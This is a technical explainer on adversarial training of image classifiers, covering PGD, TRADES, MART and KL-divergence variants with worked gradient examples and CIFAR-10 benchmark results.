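# Soft targets and consistency losses in adversarial training

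## The training problem, the standard method and the losses involved

Adversarial training teaches a neural network classifier to resist inputs altered to fool it. A search procedure changes each input, within a fixed limit, to worsen the model's prediction as much as possible. The training step then adjusts the model's weights to improve its prediction on the altered input. The standard method trains the model to assign all of the probability to the correct class, such as "cat". Some later methods instead use a soft target, a probability distribution that can spread over several classes. Many of them use a consistency loss, which penalises disagreement between the model's predictions for different versions of the same input. Much of this work concerns image classifiers, and many of its results come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

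### Adversarial examples and two kinds of accuracy

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. The threat model sets that limit by specifying which changes an attacker may make. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines both formally. Suppose a classifier g gives each class a score and correctly assigns an image x to class c. The threat model is the set of valid images within distance ε of x. An image z in that set is an adversarial example if g gives a class other than c the highest score for z.

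The usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, written ℓ∞. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the common limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, so an attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than about 3% of its range. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopt this limit in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, and assume that the attacker knows the model completely. Researchers picked limits this small so that no allowed change should alter the true label. The standard method relies on this assumption when it reuses the original label for the altered picture.

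Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy would ideally be the share it classifies correctly under every allowed change, but Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, evaluators run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. A better attack can only lower this count, so the reported figure is an upper bound and means little unless the attack is named.

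### The min-max problem and projected gradient descent

A classifier first computes one raw score per class, its logits z. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

The temperature τ is 1 unless a method sets it otherwise. Raising it flattens the distribution without changing the order of the classes. For example, a prediction of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) becomes roughly (0.42, 0.32, 0.26) at τ = 2. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p_y for a one-hot label (probability 1 on the correct class y, 0 on the rest).

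Training of this kind leaves networks almost defenceless. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured a wide CIFAR-10 network at 95.2% on clean images and 3.5% under attack within the 8/255 limit. Their remedy was to put the attacker inside the training objective:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, S for the allowed changes, L for the loss, and E for the average over the training data. The inner maximisation searches for the allowed change that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimisation trains the weights to reduce that loss.

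Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite the name climbs the loss:

1. Start from the original image plus random noise that stays within ε at every pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, keep only its sign, and move the pixel by a fixed step α in that direction.
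3. Project: move any pixel that has gone more than ε from its original value, or out of the valid range, back to the nearest permitted value. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

Using the sign suits the ℓ∞ limit because the limit applies to each pixel separately, so there is no reason to move some pixels less than others. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. A pixel with original value 100 may then range from 92 to 108. If the noise starts it at 105 and the gradient is positive throughout, the first step moves it to 107. The second moves it to 109, which is clipped back to 108, and every later step also ends at 108.

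Mądry and colleagues tested PGD by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. This was an empirical regularity, not a guarantee, and Croce and Hein later traced some failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. Searching too weakly during training does harm robustness, though. When Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network on examples from a single gradient step, it scored 95.1% against that one-step attack and 0.0% against PGD.

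Once the search has produced the altered images, the code treats them as constants and updates the weights as in ordinary training. *ExGrad* (2026), a recent method built on the same loop, also holds the images fixed while it computes gradients for the weights. This needs some justification, because the worst change to an image depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, which says that if a single δ maximises the loss, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that δ. Small changes in the weights shift this δ, but the shift has no first-order effect on the maximum loss.

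The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold, because common network units make the loss non-smooth and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on altered inputs fell steadily during training. The theorem also requires the search and the weight update to use the same loss. A method that searches with one loss and trains on another may still work well, but the theorem does not justify it.

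Madry-style training, which uses PGD examples and cross-entropy to the one-hot label, gave the wide network 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack but reduced its clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. It is also slow, because each of the seven search steps adds a forward and backward pass through the network to every weight update.

Later work mostly reports robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard test that runs four attacks in a fixed order, each on the images the model still classifies correctly after the previous ones. The first is a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size. The second is the same variant aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss built from logit differences. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and needs no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if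 the model classifies the original correctly and all four attacks fail.

On the CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues released, Croce and Hein measured 87.14% accuracy on clean images and 44.04% under AutoAttack, three points below the robust accuracy reported earlier. In *Less is More* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues found that two of AutoAttack's four attacks, the PGD variants, accounted for nearly every success on three ordinary robust models. On a fourth model, which had gradient masking (gradient attacks fail although damaging changes exist), Square Attack raised the success rate from about 76% to 86%.

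*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average clean accuracy of 87.49% and an average robust accuracy of 53.44% for 98 robust CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust model reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The models differ in size, training data and method, so the rise in robust accuracy from 44% to 75% does not measure the effect of any single change, including a change of loss.

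### Cross-entropy, KL divergence and soft labels

Replacing the one-hot label requires a loss that compares two distributions. Let q be the target and p the prediction, with natural logarithms throughout:

CE(q, p) = −Σ q_i log p_i

H(q) = −Σ q_i log q_i

KL(q||p) = Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i)

The relevant quantities are the cross-entropy, the entropy of the target, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The survey *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) explains KL divergence as the extra bits needed to encode samples from the target with a code built for the prediction. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match.

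Splitting the logarithm in the third line gives KL(q||p) = Σ q_i log q_i − Σ q_i log p_i. The first sum is −H(q) and the second, with its minus sign, is CE(q, p). Hence

CE(q, p) = H(q) + KL(q||p)

If the target q is fixed, its entropy H(q) is constant and contributes nothing to the gradient, so minimising KL divergence to q is the same as training on soft labels with cross-entropy. For a one-hot label, H(q) is zero and the two losses are equal.

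The order of the arguments matters. KL(q||p) becomes very large when the prediction assigns almost no probability to a class that has substantial probability in the target, so it forces the model to cover every such class. KL(p||q) penalizes a prediction less for concentrating on one of them. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), which studies classifiers trained on the full distribution of human annotators' answers, uses KL(q||p), partly because only that direction agrees with soft-label cross-entropy.

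The gradient on the logits is short enough to derive. At temperature 1, the quotient rule gives the softmax derivative ∂p_j/∂z_i = p_j(δ_ij − p_i), where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise; *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) has the steps in full. Dividing by p_j gives the derivative of log p_j, so

∂CE/∂z_i = −Σ_j q_j(δ_ij − p_i) = −q_i + p_i Σ_j q_j = p_i − q_i

The last step uses the fact that the target probabilities add up to 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is therefore the predicted probability minus the target probability. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, prove this equivalence for adversarial training with a teacher, a separate, already trained network whose output serves as q. Their proof holds the altered input and the teacher's output fixed.

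Gradients from soft targets shrink roughly as 1/T² as the temperature T rises. The chain rule contributes one factor of 1/T, and the flattened distributions are closer together by roughly another factor of T. *Feature-map-level Online Adversarial Knowledge Distillation* (2020) therefore multiplies its KL term by T².

### A worked example

Suppose a three-class model predicts p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for an altered image, and the first class is correct. We can compare the one-hot target with a soft target that still favours the first class.

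| Target q | Cross-entropy | Target's entropy | KL(q\|\|p) | Gradient on the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.887 | 0.802 | 0.085 | (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) |

The soft target has the larger loss and the smaller gradient. Of its 0.887 loss, 0.802 is the target's entropy, which training cannot reduce, so the raw losses in the two rows are not directly comparable. The gradient in the last column determines how the model is updated. One step of size 1 against the gradient, taken directly on the logits, gives probabilities of about (0.68, 0.18, 0.14) under the one-hot target and (0.57, 0.26, 0.17) under the soft one.

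A smaller learning rate would not have the same effect, because the two targets move the prediction towards different distributions. Once the prediction reaches (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the soft target gives a gradient of zero, while the one-hot label still gives (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). At (0.9, 0.06, 0.04), the soft-target gradient has changed sign to (0.2, −0.14, −0.06), so training lowers the model's confidence in the first class. Melis and colleagues, in their distillation paper, describe this using margins, the gaps between logits. With a soft target, the best margin between classes i and j is log(q_i/q_j), which here is about 1.25 for the first two classes. With a one-hot label, there is no best margin, because the loss keeps falling towards zero as the margin grows without limit.

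In adversarial training, soft targets stop rewarding ever greater confidence on the images the search has damaged most. They are therefore a possible remedy for robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on the test set late in training while it still rises on the training set. The benefit depends on the target being sensible. If the target had been (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the gradient would have been (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), and training would have moved the model away from the correct class.

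*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) shows that rounding can leave a non-zero gradient even when the student's and target's logits are identical. In one example, rounding reverses the sign of a gradient entry. The true gradients in that example were below one ten-millionth, so the problem concerns a student that already agrees almost perfectly with its target.

### When the target moves with the weights

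None of this holds if the target depends on the weights being trained. The main case is TRADES, which trains with cross-entropy on clean inputs plus β times the worst-case KL divergence between the predictions on clean and altered inputs. Here the target q is the model's own prediction on the clean image, so changing the weights changes both p and q, and H(q) is no longer constant. *SORA* (2026) uses the recommended β = 6 for CIFAR-10.

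*ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) splits the gradient of such a disagreement term into two parts, one with the clean prediction frozen and one with the altered prediction frozen. The first part is the familiar p − q, which acts on the logits of the altered image. The second acts on the logits of the clean image, and for KL divergence the softmax derivative gives q_i(log(q_i/p_i) − KL(q||p)). With q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) as before, this equals (0.176, −0.098, −0.078). A training step therefore raises the logit of the first class on the altered image and lowers it on the clean one, which brings the two predictions closer together but makes the model somewhat less confident on clean images.

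Replacing KL divergence with cross-entropy now reverses the effect, although it made no difference when the target was fixed. The gradient on the clean logits becomes (−0.136, 0.063, 0.072), and training makes the clean prediction more confident, because cross-entropy includes the target's entropy, which is lower for a sharper target. Anyone reading a paper or its code therefore has to check which of the two losses the method uses.

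A stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as a constant when computing gradients, removes the difference. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) applies one to the clean prediction in its KL term, so within a single update p − q is the whole gradient of that term at temperature 1. The target still changes during training because each update slightly changes the network's clean predictions.

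### Target, search loss and distance

Every method of this kind needs a target distribution, a loss for the search to maximise, and a distance between target and prediction for the weight update to minimise. Madry-style training uses the one-hot label as the target and cross-entropy for both search and update. TRADES uses the clean prediction as the target and KL divergence for both, alongside its ordinary loss on clean images. The search and the update can also differ, as when a method takes its target from a teacher but searches with cross-entropy to the one-hot label. A method can also measure distance between the networks' internal features instead of their output probabilities.

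A distillation experiment by Melis and colleagues shows how much robustness depends on searching for adversarial images during training. They trained CIFAR-10 students to match an adversarially trained teacher's outputs on clean images, using KL divergence as the distance. A student that saw only clean images reached 81.32% clean accuracy and 0.52% accuracy under AutoAttack at the 8/255 limit. A student trained to match the same teacher outputs on PGD-altered images reached 77.08% clean accuracy and 41.64% under AutoAttack.

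## Using the model's clean prediction as the target

A classifier can supply its own soft target without a separate teacher, because its prediction on the unaltered image is a distribution over the classes. TRADES trains the classifier's prediction on the altered image to match that distribution. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method and motivated it with a theory of binary classification.

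### Natural error and boundary error

Suppose there are two classes, Y = +1 and Y = −1. The network outputs a single score f(x) and predicts the class that matches the score's sign, so a prediction is correct when f(X)Y is positive. Zhang and colleagues define three error rates:

R_nat = P[ f(X)Y ≤ 0 ]

R_rob = P[ f(X′)Y ≤ 0 for some X′ within ε of X ]

R_bdy = P[ f(X)Y > 0, and f(X)f(X′) ≤ 0 for some X′ within ε of X ]

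The natural error R_nat is one minus clean accuracy, and the robust error R_rob is one minus robust accuracy under a perfect attack. The boundary error R_bdy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that an allowed change can push across its decision boundary.

An input can add to the robust error in two ways. Either the model already misclassifies it, in which case X′ = X satisfies the condition, or the model classifies it correctly and some allowed change flips the sign. No input can do both, so

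R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

A toy distribution shows that the two parts can conflict. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and divide that range into strips of width ε labeled −1 and +1 in turn. The Bayes classifier follows the strips exactly, so its natural error is 0. But every point lies within ε of a strip with the opposite label, so an attacker who can move x by up to ε can flip every prediction. With ε = 0.1, for example, moving x from 0.23 to 0.19 flips the prediction from −1 to +1. The boundary error and robust error are therefore both 1. A classifier that always answers +1 has a natural error of 1/2, but no attack can change its answer, so its boundary error is 0 and its robust error is 1/2.

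Which of the two is better depends on the weight given to the boundary error. If we minimise R_nat + w·R_bdy, the objective is w for the Bayes classifier and 1/2 for the constant one, so the Bayes classifier is better when w is below 1/2. The weight β in TRADES controls the same kind of trade-off.

The conflict arises here because the true label changes within distance ε, which the perturbation limits used for images are meant to prevent. The example proves that a trade-off can exist, but it is not evidence that one is unavoidable on CIFAR-10. Critics have also objected to a definition of robustness under which the Bayes classifier counts as wrong at 0.19, even though its answer there is correct.

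### The upper bound and the step to many classes

These error rates count mistakes, so they have no useful gradient. Training usually minimizes a surrogate loss φ applied to f(X)Y instead, such as the hinge loss φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0). Zhang and colleagues require φ to be classification-calibrated, which means that wherever one label is more likely than the other, scores with the wrong sign must have a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. A function ψ that depends on φ then converts excess surrogate loss into excess error. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ.

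Write R_φ(f) for the average surrogate loss, and R*_φ and R*_nat for the lowest values that any classifier can reach. Theorem 3.1 states that for any λ > 0 and any non-negative calibrated φ with φ(0) ≥ 1,

R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ) + E[ max over X′ of φ(f(X)f(X′)/λ) ]

The first term on the right bounds the excess natural error and comes from older work on calibrated losses. The second bounds the boundary error. With the hinge loss, for example, if an allowed change crosses the decision boundary, f(X)f(X′) is zero or negative, so the loss is at least 1. The second term therefore contributes at least 1 for every input that counts towards the boundary error and at least 0 for every other input.

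This second term no longer contains the label Y. It compares the score on the altered input with the score on the clean one, and this comparison is the theoretical origin of the clean-prediction target. Dropping the label loosens the bound, because the term now also penalizes misclassified inputs near the boundary.

Theorem 3.2 gives a matching lower bound for losses that tend to zero at large positive arguments. For any gap between robust error and R*_nat, there are a distribution, a classifier and a value of λ that bring the upper bound arbitrarily close to equality. Therefore, no smaller bound of the same form can hold for every distribution and classifier. However, the theorem shows only that such a distribution and classifier exist. It does not establish whether the bound is close for a trained network on photographs, or whether minimising the right-hand side also minimises the robust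 error.

Zhang and colleagues checked the bound on handwritten digits, using a small network and the hinge loss to separate 1s from 3s. For λ between 2 and 5, the two sides differed by 0.0059 to 0.0068, which they describe as very small. But the robust error was only 0.0057 to 0.0066, so the bound was about twice the error, and almost any bound on this task would be small in absolute terms.

Several further steps separate the theorem from the loss that people train with. Zhang and colleagues drop ψ⁻¹ for simplicity and let λ absorb its effect. They then replace φ with a multi-class loss L and move λ outside it:

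min over f of E[ L(f(X), Y) + max over X′ of L(f(X), f(X′))/λ ]

Zhang and colleagues call their extension to many classes a heuristic, which is fair because both theorems cover only the binary case. The choice of L also matters. Zhang and colleagues say they use cross-entropy in their experiments, whereas *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) and most later work write the second term of TRADES as KL divergence.

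With two classes, cross-entropy keeps the property used in the proof, because it is at least one bit whenever the clean and altered predictions fall on opposite sides of 1/2. KL divergence loses this property because it subtracts the entropy of the clean prediction. For example, a clean prediction of (0.51, 0.49) and an altered one of (0.49, 0.51) favour different classes, yet their KL divergence is only 0.0008. In its usual form, TRADES therefore penalises changes in the prediction, but a small penalty does not guarantee that the predicted class stays the same.

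### The training algorithm

With β = 1/λ, the usual loss for one image is

CE(clean prediction, y) + β · KL(clean prediction || altered prediction)

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues process batches of 128 images as follows:

1. Copy each image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.001, because the gradient of the divergence is zero at the clean image itself.
2. Run ten PGD steps of size 0.007 from this copy, within ε = 0.031, to maximise the divergence while the clean prediction stays fixed.
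3. Compute the full loss on the clean image and its altered copy, and take one gradient step on the weights.

The limit of 0.031 is slightly below 8/255 (0.0314). The search does not use the label, so the robustness term can also use unlabelled images. The clean cross-entropy does not depend on the altered image, so maximising the divergence also maximises the whole loss. TRADES therefore uses the same loss for search and update, as Danskin's theorem requires.

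In the earlier worked example, the clean prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the altered prediction of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) give a clean cross-entropy of 0.357 and a divergence of 0.085. At β = 6, the second term is 0.51, more than half of the total loss of about 0.87.

### How much accuracy β costs

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and attacked each model with 20 steps of PGD. Results for six of these values are below. The boundary error this attack found is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

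| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Boundary error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 64.78 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 46.41 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 42.33 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 37.00 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 34.15 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 31.08 |

The gain in robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy lost shrinks quickly as β increases. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 6.0, and the last step, from 4 to 5, lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.4. On handwritten digits, the same range of β raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points, probably because the task is easier.

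Zhang and colleagues compared TRADES with Madry-style training on the larger network WRN-34-10, again using a 20-step PGD attack. The Madry-style model had 87.30% clean and 47.04% robust accuracy. TRADES improved both at β = 1, to 88.64% and 49.14%, and reached 84.92% and 56.61% at β = 6. Compared with the Madry-style model, TRADES at β = 6 had a higher natural error (15.1% versus 12.7%) but a lower measured boundary error (28.3% versus 40.3%).

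These figures are from 2019, under what is now a weak attack. Running PGD for 1,000 steps lowered the β = 6 model only to 56.43%, but extra steps do not fix the weaknesses that Croce and Hein found in PGD's fixed step size and loss. Under AutoAttack, the same kind of network scores lower, and its advantage over Madry-style training varies between papers. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) measured 51.75% for TRADES and 46.26% for Madry-style training. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) measured 52.92% for TRADES and 51.63% for Madry-style training. The TRADES figures are close, so most of the disagreement is about how well the Madry-style baseline can do.

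### How the KL term moves the clean prediction

*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) points out that TRADES takes gradients through its predictions on both the clean and adversarial images. Training can therefore shrink the KL term by moving either prediction towards the other. Any network that gives every image the same prediction has a KL term of zero, like the constant classifier in the toy example. Only the clean cross-entropy keeps training from producing such a network.

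In the worked example, the KL term can outweigh the label term's effect on the clean prediction. The clean prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the first class is correct, so the label term has a gradient of (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) on the clean logits. The KL term adds β times (0.176, −0.098, −0.078). At β = 1 the sum is (−0.12, 0.10, 0.02), and a training step still raises the logit of the correct class. At β = 6 the sum is (0.76, −0.39, −0.37), and the step lowers that logit. The change from raising to lowering occurs at β of about 1.7.

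This calculation assumes that the clean logits can change independently. In a real network, the same weights also produce the logits for the altered image. At β = 6, the gradient on those logits is (−1.2, 0.6, 0.6), so gradient descent raises the correct class's logit. Because the two images are nearly identical, part of that increase carries over to the clean prediction. The balance also changes during training. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found from gradient magnitudes that the clean cross-entropy dominates TRADES in the first epochs.

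Waseda and colleagues studied the two movements separately, using a related loss. They trained the network to classify both clean and altered images, and added to the loss the cosine distance between its internal features for the two. They split that distance into a half that moves only the altered features, which they call purification, and a half that moves only the clean features, which they call corruption. With both halves active, the gradients of the distance and the classification loss pointed in opposing directions for over 40% of the network's parameters. The conflict was strong with only the corruption half active and largely disappeared with only the purification half.

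A stop-gradient on the clean side, the obvious remedy, improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack in only two of four cases across two networks and two datasets. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 82.93% to 82.47% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.50% to 45.21%. Waseda and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using averages over the batch. Clean and altered images have different averages, and the stop-gradient removes part of the gradient that kept them similar. When ResNet-18 kept separate averages for the two kinds of image during training, it reached 84.35% clean accuracy and 47.96% AutoAttack accuracy without the stop-gradient, and 85.51% and 49.30% with it.

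The clean-side gradient seems to do harm, but removing it helps mainly after a second change, which also helps by itself. Waseda and colleagues report the same two problems in TRADES and find that making its KL term one-sided improves results. Their complete method also adds a small prediction network and compares features at several layers. On ResNet-18, it reached 87.82% clean accuracy and 49.02% under AutoAttack, compared with 81.25% and 48.54% for TRADES. Nearly all of the improvement is in clean accuracy, as one would expect if the clean prediction is no longer pulled toward the adversarial one.

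### Which prediction comes first in the divergence

Zhang and colleagues note that the two predictions in the robustness term can be swapped. Wang and colleagues put the clean prediction first, as does *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, while *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) puts the prediction on the altered input first in its versions of both TRADES and a later variant. The order makes little difference when the two predictions are close, but a large one when an attack succeeds completely.

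Suppose the clean prediction is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the altered one is (0.001, 0.998, 0.001), which is confidently wrong. The gradient formulas for the two arguments give:

| Loss | Gradient on the altered logits | Gradient on the clean logits |
|---|---|---|
| KL(clean \|\| altered) | (−0.98, 0.99, −0.01) | (0.16, −0.11, −0.04) |
| KL(altered \|\| clean) | (−0.01, 0.02, −0.01) | (0.98, −0.99, 0.01) |

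With the clean prediction first, nearly all of the correction goes to the altered image, where the mistake is. In the reverse order, the altered logits receive almost no gradient because the softmax is saturated there, and the loss pushes the correct clean prediction towards the wrong class. Adding a stop-gradient on the clean side in that order would leave almost nothing to learn from this image. Adversarially trained networks are seldom this confident under attack, so this case is extreme, but it is still a good reason to keep the clean prediction first.

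### Decoupled KL divergence

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, rewrite the KL term so that each of the two movements has its own loss. Let q be the clean prediction and p the altered one, and let Δ_jk be the gap between logits j and k. They prove that KL(q||p) has the same gradients as the sum of

¼ Σ_j Σ_k q_j q_k (Δ_jk clean − Δ_jk altered)²

−Σ_j q_j log p_j

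provided that the weights q_j q_k and the altered gaps count as constants in the first line, and q counts as a constant in the second. The first line is a weighted squared error between logit gaps, and it moves only the clean logits. The second is cross-entropy with a soft label, and it moves only the altered logits.

The second half of the claim is the familiar p − q. For the first half, differentiate the squared error with respect to clean logit i:

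Σ_k q_i q_k (Δ_ik clean − Δ_ik altered)

Differences between logits equal differences between log-probabilities, so Δ_ik is log q_i − log q_k for the clean prediction and log p_i − log p_k for the altered one. Since the q_k add up to 1, the sum becomes q_i(log(q_i/p_i) − KL(q||p)), which is the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the clean logits. The two forms of the loss have the same gradients but different values, so their loss plots are not comparable.

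The weights show when the clean prediction can move freely. For q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the gap between the first two classes has weight 0.14. For q = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the weight is 0.0098, about a fourteenth as much. Images that the model classifies confidently therefore contribute almost nothing to the squared error. The weights also depend on a single prediction, which can be badly wrong for a hard or unusual image.

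Cui and colleagues make three changes. They let the squared error act on the altered logits as well as the clean ones. They raise the weights to the power 0.4, which shrinks the fourteenfold difference above to about threefold. And they compute the weights from class-level information instead of from each image's own prediction. Their test on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, adds the changes one at a time:

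| Loss | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.87 | 30.29 |
| Decoupled form, same gradients | 62.54 | 30.20 |
| Squared error also moves altered logits | 62.69 | 30.42 |
| Smoother weights | 64.15 | 31.70 |
| Class-level weights | 65.76 | 31.91 |

The first two rows should be identical in theory, so their differences of 0.33 and 0.09 points give a rough idea of the noise between runs. The first change had an effect of about that size. This is unsurprising, because the squared error was already active on the clean side in adversarial training. The change matters more in distillation, where the teacher's logits are frozen and the squared error otherwise has no effect. It raised a student's accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, from 71.03% to 71.60%. In adversarial training, most of the robustness gain came from the smoother weights,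 and the class-level weights mainly improved clean accuracy.

Waseda and colleagues block the gradient to the clean prediction, while Cui and colleagues keep it and strengthen it for images with confident predictions. Both report better clean accuracy, so not every movement of the clean prediction can be harmful, but the two losses differ in too many other ways to tell which movements are.

Sournac and colleagues independently tested Improved KL (IKL), the predecessor of this loss, which has the two-sided squared error and class-level weights. They trained WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with three random seeds per method. With basic image augmentation, IKL reached 85.04% clean accuracy and 56.18% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.53% and 52.92% for TRADES. But TRADES combined with adversarial weight perturbation, which also perturbs the network's weights during training, reached 84.89% and 55.85%.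 The difference between this combination and IKL is within the spread between seeds.

The ranking also depends on augmentation. When training images had random patches masked out, TRADES with weight perturbation beat IKL on both clean accuracy (85.40% against 82.67%) and AutoAttack accuracy (56.39% against 55.85%). With AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of an image, IKL was three points more robust and varied far less between seeds. Across both measures and four kinds of augmentation, TRADES with weight perturbation averaged 70.29% and IKL 69.90%.

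Sournac and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. Their method trains a network to output the parameters of a distribution over class probabilities and penalises changes in those parameters under attack. When they replaced IKL with ordinary KL in that penalty and changed nothing else, the average of clean and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 71.51% to 70.61%. IKL probably helps a little, but less than a comparison with plain TRADES suggests.

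### Giving misclassified images more weight

The clean prediction is a poor target when it is wrong. If the model mistakes a clean picture of a cat for a dog, the KL term trains it to classify the altered picture as a dog too. Wang and colleagues examined such misclassified images before proposing a variant called MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training).

They first trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with Madry-style adversarial training, then took the 13% of training images that it misclassified without any attack and an equally large set that it classified correctly. They retrained the network several times, treating one of these sets differently each time. Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed during training sharply reduced robust accuracy, while leaving the correctly classified images unperturbed had only a slight effect. Using a weak one-step attack on the misclassified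 images hardly changed robust accuracy. Adding a KL term to the loss on the misclassified images improved it considerably, and by more than adding the term for the correctly classified images.

MART therefore scales the KL term by how little probability the clean prediction gives to the correct class. With p for the altered prediction and q for the clean one, its loss is

−log p_y − log(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k) + λ · KL(q||p) · (1 − q_y)

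Here λ multiplies the robustness term, as β does in TRADES. The first two terms are cross-entropy to the true label and an extra penalty on the most probable wrong class, both computed on the altered image. The KL term is multiplied by 0.3 when the clean prediction gives the correct class a probability of 0.7, and by 0.8 when that probability is 0.2.

MART stresses agreement with the clean prediction most where that prediction is worst, but it also applies the label directly to the altered image, whereas TRADES uses only the KL term there. MART has no separate cross-entropy on clean images, so the label affects the clean prediction only through the factor 1 − q_y, which training can reduce by raising the probability of the correct class. Unlike TRADES, MART searches for the altered image by maximising cross-entropy to the one-hot label.

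MART's advantage over TRADES is not consistent under AutoAttack. Waseda and colleagues found MART more robust only for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 (26.04% against 23.60%). TRADES was more robust for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (48.54% against 47.83%) and for WRN-34-10 on both datasets, by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on CIFAR-100. MART had slightly higher clean accuracy in three of the four cases.

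## Choosing the loss that drives the worst-case search

TRADES and MART both penalise the KL divergence between the model's predictions on the clean and altered images. To find the altered image, TRADES maximises that divergence, while MART maximises cross-entropy with the label. Zhang and colleagues contrast TRADES with adversarial logit pairing, an older method that also maximises cross-entropy in the search but then penalises the distance between the two images' logits. Other methods maximise a margin, or a sum of two losses. The choice of search loss determines which altered images the model trains on, even when the outer loss stays the same.

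### What each search climbs

Let q be the prediction on the clean image, p the prediction on the altered image, and z the altered image's logits. The search holds q and the weights fixed and changes only the pixels. The last column gives the gradient at the clean image when q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the first class is correct.

| Search loss | Formula | Gradient on the altered logits | At the clean image |
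|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | p minus the one-hot label | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) |
| KL divergence | KL(q\|\|p) | p − q | (0, 0, 0) |
| Margin | max over k ≠ y of z_k, minus z_y | +1 for the strongest wrong class, −1 for y | (−1, 1, 0) |

An attack succeeds when the margin rises above zero, so a margin search directly maximises the quantity that determines success. Maximising cross-entropy, which is only a proxy for the margin, raises every wrong logit in proportion to its probability, and this can spread the attack over too many classes.

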